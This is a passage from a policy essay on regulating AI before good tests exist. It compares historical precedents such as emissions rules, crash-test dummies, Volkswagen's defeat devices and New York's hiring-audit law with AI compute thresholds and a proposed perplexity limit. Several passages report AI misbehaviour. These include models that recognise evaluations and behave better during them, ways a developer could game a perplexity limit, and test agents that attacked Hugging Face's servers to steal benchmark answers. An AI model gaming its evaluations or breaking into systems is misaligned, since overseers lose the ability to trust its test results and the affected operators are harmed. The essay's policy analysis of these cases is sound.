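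Carmakers warned that the deadline was impossible. The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* collects such predictions, including a General Motors vice president's 1972 statement to Congress that fitting converters to all 1975 models might conceivably stop the company's production completely. Production did not stop, but the companies did need more time. In 1973 the EPA gave them an extra year to meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits and set looser limits in the meantime. Most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. After further postponements, Congress set a new timetable in 1977 and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram per mile.

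New cars first met the amended standards in 1981, according to the EPA, six years after the original deadline for most of the cut. These cars had oxygen sensors, on-board computers and more sophisticated converters. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), although later standards contributed much of that improvement.

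Carmakers still had to fit better equipment during the extensions, because interim limits stayed in force. The EU set no such interim requirements when it postponed its high-risk AI duties. Legislators who cannot keep a deadline can still require whatever is feasible in the meantime.

The Clean Air Act is a weaker precedent for AI evaluation than it first appears, because regulators could measure pollution. It supports requiring developers to build better safeguards when someone can test whether they work, but provides much less support for limiting a danger that nobody can yet measure.

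### The crash-test dummy

The closest parallel to a dispute over AI tests comes from American car safety. In 1966 Congress gave federal regulators the power to set safety standards for cars, but required those standards to be "stated in objective terms". Regulators soon found that too few people wore seatbelts, so they proposed automatic protection, such as airbags or belts that move into place by themselves. They eventually set August 1975 as the deadline for all new cars to have it.

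Testers checked a car by putting a human-shaped dummy inside, crashing the car into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and measuring the forces on the dummy. The car failed if the forces exceeded set limits. But the standard described the dummy so loosely that two laboratories could both follow it and build different dummies, so the same car might pass at one laboratory and fail at the other.

The agency admitted in 1971 that its specifications were inadequate and promised to improve them, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). In the meantime, if a car failed the agency's test but passed a properly conducted test by its manufacturer, the agency would not penalise the manufacturer if differences between dummies explained the conflicting results. This was fair to manufacturers, but it meant that a car could fail an official test without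 consequence.

The court accepted that the agency had good evidence for requiring automatic protection, but it sent the standard back. According to the D.C. Circuit's later summary in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), it did so because the dummies were not uniform enough and lacked several characteristics of the human body. In a separate opinion in *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation*, one judge disagreed that the standard was invalid and thought the agency could make carmakers develop or refine the testing devices as part of developing the new technology.

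That disagreement was about whether the agency or the manufacturers must develop the test. If the agency has to develop it, manufacturers can challenge each flaw while they go on selling the old product. Manufacturers who have to develop the test themselves have a reason to fix its flaws, but they may also design one that suits them.

The agency published a detailed specification for a standard dummy in August 1973, about eight months after the ruling. If bad measurement had been the main obstacle, automatic protection should have followed fairly soon.

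The 1972 rule also allowed an interim system that prevented a car from starting until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned it and gave itself a veto over some future standards. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found automatic protection technically and economically feasible, but he feared public resistance and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, rejected that plan in 1977 and ordered automatic protection to be phased in from the 1982 model year.

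By then regulators had much better evidence. The D.C. Circuit counted more than 2,000 airbag crash tests since 1969, including 188 with human volunteers. But more people than expected had died in frontal accidents in the 12,000 airbag cars then on American roads. The court considered that sample too small to refute the tests and upheld the rule, but said an agency relying on experiments must watch what happens on the road and make changes where necessary.

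The next administration cancelled the requirement in 1981. The Supreme Court found the cancellation unlawful in 1983, and the law began requiring automatic protection with 1987 models, about 11 years after the August 1975 deadline. Public irritation, changes of government and industry resistance account for far more of that delay than the inadequate dummy, which accounts for less than a year.

The measurement gap involving the crash-test dummy was a real legal obstacle in 1972, and it stopped the rule. Regulators closed the gap, but politicians then postponed the rule for other reasons. This is the kind of evidence needed for the last of the four tests of the causal argument.

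The wording of the 1966 law also mattered. Congress had required objective standards, so a court could reject a crash-test dummy that gave variable results. Under the 1852 steamboat law, by contrast, inspectors could lower a boiler's permitted pressure on their own judgment if they gave reasons. An imperfect test may therefore be lawful under one statute but not another, so the drafters of AI laws partly decide how good the science has to be.

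### Two cases of waiting

A 2012 EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, restricted chemicals that disrupt the hormones of people or animals before the EU had adopted scientific criteria for identifying them. The law required the European Commission to adopt those criteria by 13 December 2013.

The Commission missed the deadline. Scientists disagreed about the criteria, particularly about whether a chemical's potency should matter, and industry warned of the cost of a broad definition. The Commission decided to assess the economic impact before setting the criteria. Sweden sued, with support from the European Parliament and the Council, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken a clear legal duty. The court found that the law did not require the Commission to do an impact assessment first.

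The court could declare the delay illegal, but it could not write the criteria itself. The Commission did not adopt criteria for biocides until 2017, and they applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline. In the meantime, the law treated chemicals with certain cancer and reproductive classifications as hormone disruptors, but those classifications were a poor proxy for the harm. The scientific dispute was real, so better science might have shortened the wait, but the dispute does not explain why the Commission added an economic study that the law did not require.

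Tobacco is a clearer example of delay continuing after evidence was available. By 1950 British and American researchers had published studies linking smoking to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused the disease in men. A year later, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print that testimony beside a 2024 letter against California's SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is about AI.

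The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't show that the letter was wrong or written in bad faith. The evidence the doctor asked for already existed in 1965, whereas much of the evidence about catastrophic AI risk does not. The tobacco case shows that people can keep calling for evidence after it arrives. Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets in 1965 but did not give the FDA power to regulate cigarettes until 2009.

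### What made early law work

The successful laws gave somebody the means and a reason to improve the test, so they did not rely on legislators guessing the right one. The table compares the seven attempts on the conditions that seem to have mattered most.

| Case | Was there a usable test at the start? | Who could write or improve the test? | Who bore the cost of uncertainty? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
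| Steamboats, 1838 | Yes, but Congress left it out | Nobody | Mostly passengers | No detectable effect |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Yes | Board of inspectors | Owners, who needed a certificate | Fewer explosions than the trend predicted |
| Drugs, 1962 | Yes, but without an agreed standard | FDA | Manufacturers | Working standard by about 1970 |
| Car exhaust, 1970 | Yes, but cars could not pass it | EPA | Manufacturers | Amended limits met in 1981 |
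| Crash protection, 1972 | Yes, but dummies varied | Federal safety agency | Mostly car occupants | In force from 1987 models |
| EU hormone disruptors, 2012 | Disputed | European Commission | Mostly the public | Criteria applied in 2018 |
| Tobacco, 1965 | Yes, for the link to disease | No agency with full powers | Smokers | FDA powers in 2009 |

An agency needs both the power to write tests and the money to develop them. The steamboat laws are the best evidence for this. The water test was available for both the 1838 and 1852 acts, but only the 1852 act created an organisation to use it. Britain's AI Security Institute has money and skilled staff but cannot require developers to take its tests. California's SB 813 lost its planned standards commission before it became law.

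Giving an agency power and money is not enough if it can delay without consequences. The European Commission had both when it missed its deadline for hormone disruptors. The steamboat inspectors had to work faster because owners needed certificates starting in January 1853.

The burden of proof seems to matter at least as much, because it determines who gains from poor measurement. A drug company that cannot show its product works loses sales, so it will pay for a trial. A cigarette company in 1965 could keep selling while scientists argued, so it gained from every year of doubt. In the United States, developers of frontier models are mostly in the cigarette company's position. If uncertainty about a model's risks delayed its release, they would have a strong commercial reason to fund better evaluations and agree on them.

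However, moving the burden of proof to the producer works only if the producer can meet it. A drug company could run a trial in 1962, even though the FDA had not yet settled the details. Developers of the strongest AI models have no equivalent to such a trial, so a law requiring them to prove safety would amount to a ban until the science improved. Some people would welcome that, but they should defend the law as a ban. It is more realistic to require a developer to show that a particular safeguard withstands a specified attack.

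Visible harm also helped. Exploding boilers and deformed babies persuaded legislators to act, and accident counts let officials check whether the rules worked. Reliable counts did not always exist before the laws did. Before 1852, most figures on steamboat deaths came from newspapers. The 1852 act then required inspectors to collect and report information. Incident reporting under the new American AI laws could provide similar information about harms that people notice.

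Each of the successful laws began with at least a rough method that experts could refine. These cases therefore best support early AI laws where tests exist but nobody has agreed on a standard, or where qualified testers are scarce. They give little support for such laws where no valid test exists.

### Well-known successes and a faster technology

These cases cannot show how often early laws succeed, because people remember the catalytic converter for having worked. Historians write less about laws that demanded impossible measurements and then failed. The EPA credits its standards with directly sparking the converter's development, which is probably right, but agencies have an interest in celebrating their own successes. Estimating the success rate would require a list of all such laws, including the forgotten ones, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

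The sample of delays has the opposite bias. The delay in regulating tobacco is famous because it turned out badly. If legislators declined to regulate a suspected danger that proved harmless, few people would remember the decision.

Comparisons within a case are less affected by this problem. The 1838 steamboat act failed and the 1852 act seems to have worked, although both dealt with the same boats and much the same science. The crash protection standard failed in court and then stalled politically. These comparisons can't give a success rate, but they help show which parts of a law matter.

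Laws also tend to follow unusually bad years, so some improvement would often come without them. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths from boiler explosions in the eight months before the act. Langlois and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing the later years with a trend starting in 1825 instead of with the worst months.

The speed of AI development is a harder objection to answer. The typical western steamboat engine had matured by the end of the 1830s, so a water test chosen in 1852 still suited the boilers of 1860. Carmakers had years to redesign an engine while the exhaust test stayed broadly the same. But frontier models can outgrow a test within months. An agency that took about eight years to settle its methods, as the FDA did, would be writing standards for models no longer in use.

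The drug law suggests a partial answer, which is that an AI law could require a testing method instead of a fixed benchmark. The FDA never needed a new kind of test for each drug, because randomised trials work even for drugs that nobody had imagined in 1962. To test whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers can give a randomly chosen group of novices access to it, set everyone a harmless task that needs similar skills, and compare the results. The same design would work for next year's model, although each trial would take time and its results might soon be out of date.

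Countable harm is harder to replace. Steamboat inspectors learned from accidents, and the D.C. Circuit expected car regulators to do the same. That approach could work for fraud or for AI agents that break into companies' systems, which happen often enough to study. It is unacceptable for a catastrophe that might happen only once. Regulators would then have to rely almost entirely on tests before release, as the FDA tries to do with drugs. But unlike drugs, some AI models can recognise a test and could behave better until it is over. Manufacturers later built some cars that could detect emissions tests and cheat on them in the same way.

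## What goes wrong when rules follow what can be measured

A legislature without a good test for a danger can regulate a proxy, a quantity that people can already count and that seems to rise with the danger. It can then legislate without waiting for a better test, but poor measurement can still weaken the law, because a company may comply with the limit on the proxy without reducing the harm.

Proxies fail in four main ways:

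- The proxy covers the wrong systems. A rule for large models applies to a harmless large model and misses a dangerous small one.
- The rule leaves out harms without a number. An employer can count the women its software rejects, but not the women who heard about the software and didn't apply.
- Firms optimise the number. They find a way to improve the score that is cheaper than making the product safer.
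- The number stays in law after it stops tracking risk.

A benchmark score can stop being useful within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting the results. If a law passed in 2023 had placed extra duties on any model scoring above 85%, it would have singled out the strongest model at the time, but by 2025 regulators could not have used that threshold to tell the leading models apart.

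### Compute thresholds

Both the EU and California identify the most capable models by training compute. In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. California's SB 53 sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

A developer can estimate the total number of training operations in advance with a rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model predicts a token, and in about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the prediction. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every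 token.

| Invented model | Calculation | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same with 17 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, but only 50 billion used per token; 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
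| 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens written by the first model | 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, plus 4 × 10^24 to write the tokens | 4.1 × 10^24 | No | No |

The first model falls under the EU's extra duties but not under California's SB 53. About 13% more training data would put it over California's threshold too. To avoid this, a developer could stop at 16 trillion tokens and would probably lose little capability. It would have to leave some room under the threshold for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which SB 53 also counts.

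The third model has as many parameters as the first but uses a twentieth of them for each token. Developers build models this way because it greatly reduces computation with comparatively little loss of ability.

The fourth model was made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The small model can learn much of the stronger model's skill at a particular kind of task, perhaps including a dangerous one, though it won't match the stronger model at everything. The total in the table includes generating the answers but not training the stronger model, which had already been trained.

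The computing power used to run a model after training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A user can let a model reason for ten times as long before it answers, or run it a hundred times and keep the best result. Either may produce work that would otherwise have needed a larger model, but neither adds to the model's training compute.

Developers also learn to train more efficiently. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching the first model in the table would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^24 after two, and the second figure is below both lines. The estimate is an average over many models and may not hold for any particular one.

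California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP already seems to be missing important models. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he warned that a threshold at that level could miss capable models, and said that relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Illinois uses the same threshold.

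In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not hidden a large part of the total in a later training stage. But a reader replied that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to exceed 10^26. If they do, Anthropic is still covered as a developer, although many of its models are not.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this tenfold cut to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, which makes the recommendation easier to trust. But if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

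The best defence of compute thresholds is that people can apply them. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have allowed California's Attorney General to update the definition of a large developer every year. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General would have had to consider, in doing so, whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the check was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A benchmark score can't tell developers in advance whether they are covered, because nobody knows the score until the developer has paid to train the model.

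Outsiders can also check compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each at 40% of its maximum speed of 10^15 operations a second. The total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates could reject a claim of 5 × 10^24. But the inspector needs access to those records, and AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons.

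Newsom's 2024 complaint that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger therefore looks stronger now than it did then. But no other measure lets developers know as early whether a rule will apply to them.

### New York City's hiring law

Legislators can also miss most of a harm even when they choose a number that measures it more directly. In 2021 New York City enacted Local Law 144, which covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law was due to apply from January 2023, but the city postponed enforcement twice while it wrote the detailed rules, and began enforcing the law that July.

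The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. American federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using this software without violating it, although doing so may violate other laws.

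The employer must publish:

- the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool;
- where the data came from;
- the number of applicants, the selection rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.

It must also tell applicants in the city beforehand that it uses the tool.

A reader of the published summary could easily misjudge the ratio of 0.75. Even if the software treated men and women alike, a gap of at least ten selections between groups of 100 would occur by chance about 14% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

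The ratio also depends on where the employer sets the software's cut-off. If the employer lowers it so that 90 men and 80 women pass, the ratio rises to 0.89, above 0.8, although the software now rejects women at twice the rate of men. An employer could improve its published figure this way without making the software any fairer, and leave the real selection to a later interview.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the software picks good employees. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1 in a large enough sample. The required calculations leave out age and disability, although a video interview tool might well disadvantage older applicants or people with a speech impairment. A city could add a ratio for age fairly easily, but disability is harder because there are many kinds and employers often don't know who has one.

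Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The city's rules cover only tools that replace human judgment or largely determine the decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count. An employer with an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that its tool doesn't count, so the published ratios are probably better than the typical one.

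A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, which failed to route three quarters of them correctly.

Better evaluation science would have fixed little of this, because anyone with the data can already calculate an impact ratio in a few minutes. The city had a workable metric, but its law was weak because the city let employers decide whether they were covered and seldom checked. This record suggests that having a test does not protect a rule from weak drafting and enforcement, even if legislators can blame weak AI rules on missing tests.

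### A car tuned to its test

A company may cheat to improve a number that regulators measure, as Volkswagen did with emissions. American regulators published the driving pattern for their laboratory test, and Volkswagen installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software kept the emission controls fully on during a test but weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

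The laboratory test accurately measured nitrogen oxides, the pollutant regulators cared about. But regulators wrongly assumed that a car's emissions during a predictable test were representative of its emissions elsewhere. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, discovered the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens that met the limits in the laboratory exceeded them many times over on the road, while a BMW generally stayed within them.

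Volkswagen's devices were already illegal, but carmakers can also do a lot legally to improve their test results. In *From Laboratory to Road* (2016), the same council compared the official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars with their emissions in everyday driving. The gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to about 42% in 2015, largely because manufacturers learned to use the flexibility in the test procedure, for example in how they prepared the car. None of these choices had to be dishonest, but when regulators tightened the official limits, emissions on the road improved much less than official emissions.

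AI developers could do either. The evaluation research described earlier found that some models can already recognise a test, and this can happen without the developer planning it. Legal optimisation seems the more likely problem, because a developer can train a model on questions much like those in an official benchmark and then report its score honestly.

### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a new proxy for the general capability of AI models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

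Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

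Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on a limit and raise it as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. The proposal is for an agreement between companies, not a bill, but a legislature looking for a number could adopt the limit, much as legislatures adopted compute thresholds.

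A limit on perplexity would not go out of date the way a fixed compute limit does, because perplexity improves when developers find more efficient training methods. Developers can also measure perplexity before anyone outside the company uses the model. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve Anthropic published in reply includes three unreleased models from August, September and November.

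Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave that reply on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but listed "three drawbacks" to using it as the basis for a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

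OpenAI's own chart supports the objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4 would have caught GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best capability scores rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, and loss doesn't capture that kind of progress.

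Kaplan's evidence relies on another proxy, since the capability scores are also an attempt to reduce many abilities to one number. The exact gaps between scores should therefore carry little weight. But few people would dispute that o3 was more capable than GPT-4o, and the argument depends only on that ranking.

Kaplan also objected that a developer could easily game perplexity by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong. Developers normally want a good score, but under a limit on capability they would want a bad one, and making a strong model look weak is easier than the reverse.

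*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to evade a perplexity limit. A company could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite, and it would pass every limit. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had hidden.

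Sometimes nobody could tell whether a developer was cheating. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and predicts it with a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word into two tokens and predicts each with a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word the same probability (1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16), but perplexity per token is 16 for the first and 4 for the second. Measuring perplexity per character removes this difference. A company could also switch from next-token prediction to another training objective, perhaps for good technical reasons, and the parties would then have to decide what the limit meant.

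Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models, and reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a safety rule that restricts only the part of training that companies can easily measure could make AI more dangerous.

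Larsen and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but still think companies should adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They argue that an incomplete limit would gain some time and that the parties could amend it. Their main reservation is that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could advance very quickly. Their argument for the limit seems fair for an experiment among a few companies that can revise the terms in weeks, but weaker for a statute, which may take years to amend.

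The proposal also raises the question of who chooses the number. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations are "standing in for standards", although the companies that sell AI help to design and promote those evaluations. A technical standard usually has the agreement of experts and the approval of a recognised body. Perplexity has neither as a safety limit. Abdu and Jacobs worry that a technical measure can make a political choice look like a matter for engineers. A perplexity score cannot settle how much more capable than people an AI system should be allowed to become, and Altman and Brockman themselves leave that decision to society.

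### Repairing a bad proxy

Kaplan wants companies to track several measures at once, including loss, a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. This matters because a company that gathers all its own measures can distort all of them.

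Drafters who use several measures must decide whether a rule applies to models flagged by any one of them or only to models flagged by all of them. Suppose each of three measures flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated. If one flag is enough, the rule covers over 99% of dangerous models but also 27% of harmless ones. If all three are required, it covers almost no harmless models but only 51% of dangerous ones. In practice the errors would overlap, so adding measures would help less.

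The difference also affects how easily developers can avoid the rules. California's strictest duties apply only to a developer that exceeds both the compute threshold and $500 million in yearly revenue, so it can avoid them by staying below either. In the EU, a developer that keeps its training compute below the threshold may still face the extra duties, because the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including how many businesses use it.

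Another remedy is to let a threshold trigger only a closer review. If crossing 10^26 FLOP meant a ban, a developer could lose its product because of a mistake, and it would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold. If experts examine the model instead, a mistake wastes only some staff time. The reviewers can also consider harms that nobody has managed to count. Local Law 144 does not require such a review, so nobody has to investigate why a tool's ratio is 0.25. Dangerous models that never reach the threshold will still be missed unless the regulator can also choose to review models below it.

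Scheduled revision helps when a threshold goes out of date, but legislators first have to decide what it should cover. If they want to keep covering models of a given capability, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations should fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It would gradually cover smaller companies and universities. If they want to cover only the few leading developers, the threshold may instead have to rise as those companies train with more compute.

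The July 2025 version of SB 53 dealt with this conflict by excluding smaller developers. If the Attorney General found that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the legislature a proposal promptly but could not extend the definition to cover them. A small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply would have faced a duty only after the legislature passed another law. This protected small companies from sudden decisions by a regulator, but the public would have had to rely on the legislature to act quickly.

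Unannounced tests are the best remedy for a product tuned to its test. A regulator could buy access to a model as an ordinary customer and set it fresh tasks. A city could check hiring software by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex. Developers are entitled to know the method and the pass mark in advance, but they don't need to see the questions. If a model can detect tests by their style, the tasks would also have to look like normal use. Unannounced tests cannot help a regulator whose rule depends on compute, because they measure only a model's behaviour.

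The road tests exposed Volkswagen's excess emissions in 2014, but the company offered other explanations and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators, who had a better test, checked the updated cars and found that the problem remained. Volkswagen admitted the deception only when California and the EPA made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models for sale without an adequate explanation.

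## Whether legislators should wait for better measurement

Whether a legislator is right to postpone an AI rule is a separate question from why they postpone it. A legislator who does so to please an industry, but blames the state of testing, may still have made the right decision.

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so they do not say which mistake is worse. They note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. A legislature that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting would therefore typically have no new law in force until years after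 that evidence arrives.

### The case for waiting

A good argument for waiting needs four premises:

1. Rules based on poor tests misfire.
2. Bad rules are hard to remove.
3. Measurement is improving.
4. The harm that occurs in the meantime is tolerable.

Misfiring is a serious problem for a release limit, because a bad test can block a harmless model or pass a dangerous one. It is a smaller problem for process rules. Casper and colleagues give the example of a duty to register any model trained above a compute threshold. They consider the downside of a badly chosen threshold, which is unnecessary paperwork for some companies, practically negligible. A supporter of waiting can reply that a published safety report based on a weak test may make a model look safer than it is, and that an official with a report on file may not investigate further. That harm is real, but it seems much smaller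 than the harm from a mistaken ban.

The claim that bad rules are hard to remove fits AI law poorly so far. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado rewrote its law before either took effect. But both changes gave companies relief they wanted. Companies would have no such reason to oppose a useless test that every developer could pass cheaply, and large companies that had already paid to comply might defend it because it burdens new rivals. Legislators should therefore worry more about getting stuck with an ineffective rule than an expensive one. The effects of inaction can also be permanent, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights.

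Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release became harder in the year after January 2025, because models more often recognised tests and exploited loopholes in them. If that continues, a legislature that waits a year may have worse tests for its purposes than it has today.

Knowledge of the risks themselves has improved, though. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. By November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* described models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Hacking is not evidence of mass casualties, but it makes loss of control less hypothetical. Much of this evidence came from incidents, however, which weakens the case for waiting, because legislators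 learned from the kind of harm that earlier rules were meant to prevent.

The best known of these incidents is also relevant to whether the harm is tolerable. In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, reports that about 700 agents took part. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety measures, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

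*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which go well beyond disclosure. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. These proposals are not law, but the governor, who asked for more evidence in 2024, now says that California "isn’t waiting until it is too late".

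Someone who favours waiting could answer that policy ought to work this way, since the damage was limited, people learned from it, and officials responded within months. That is a fair answer for hacking, where smaller incidents give warning, but a poor one for a catastrophe without smaller precedents. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

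The case for waiting is therefore reasonable when a rule is costly and depends on a doubtful test, but weak when a rule mainly produces information.

### Two proposals for getting evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence systematically directs attention to some risks over others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily spot a model's openly hostile statements about a demographic group and train the model to stop making them, while subtler bias in its choice of words persists. There is also no record of a harm that has not yet happened. A legislator who acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to regulate harms that have already happened, that researchers can measure and that companies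 were willing to reveal.

Casper and colleagues therefore propose 15 regulatory goals, each meant to produce evidence without assuming which risks are real. Nine would have developers document something:

- the existence of each frontier model, through registration;
- its intended uses and behaviour;
- their own risk assessments;
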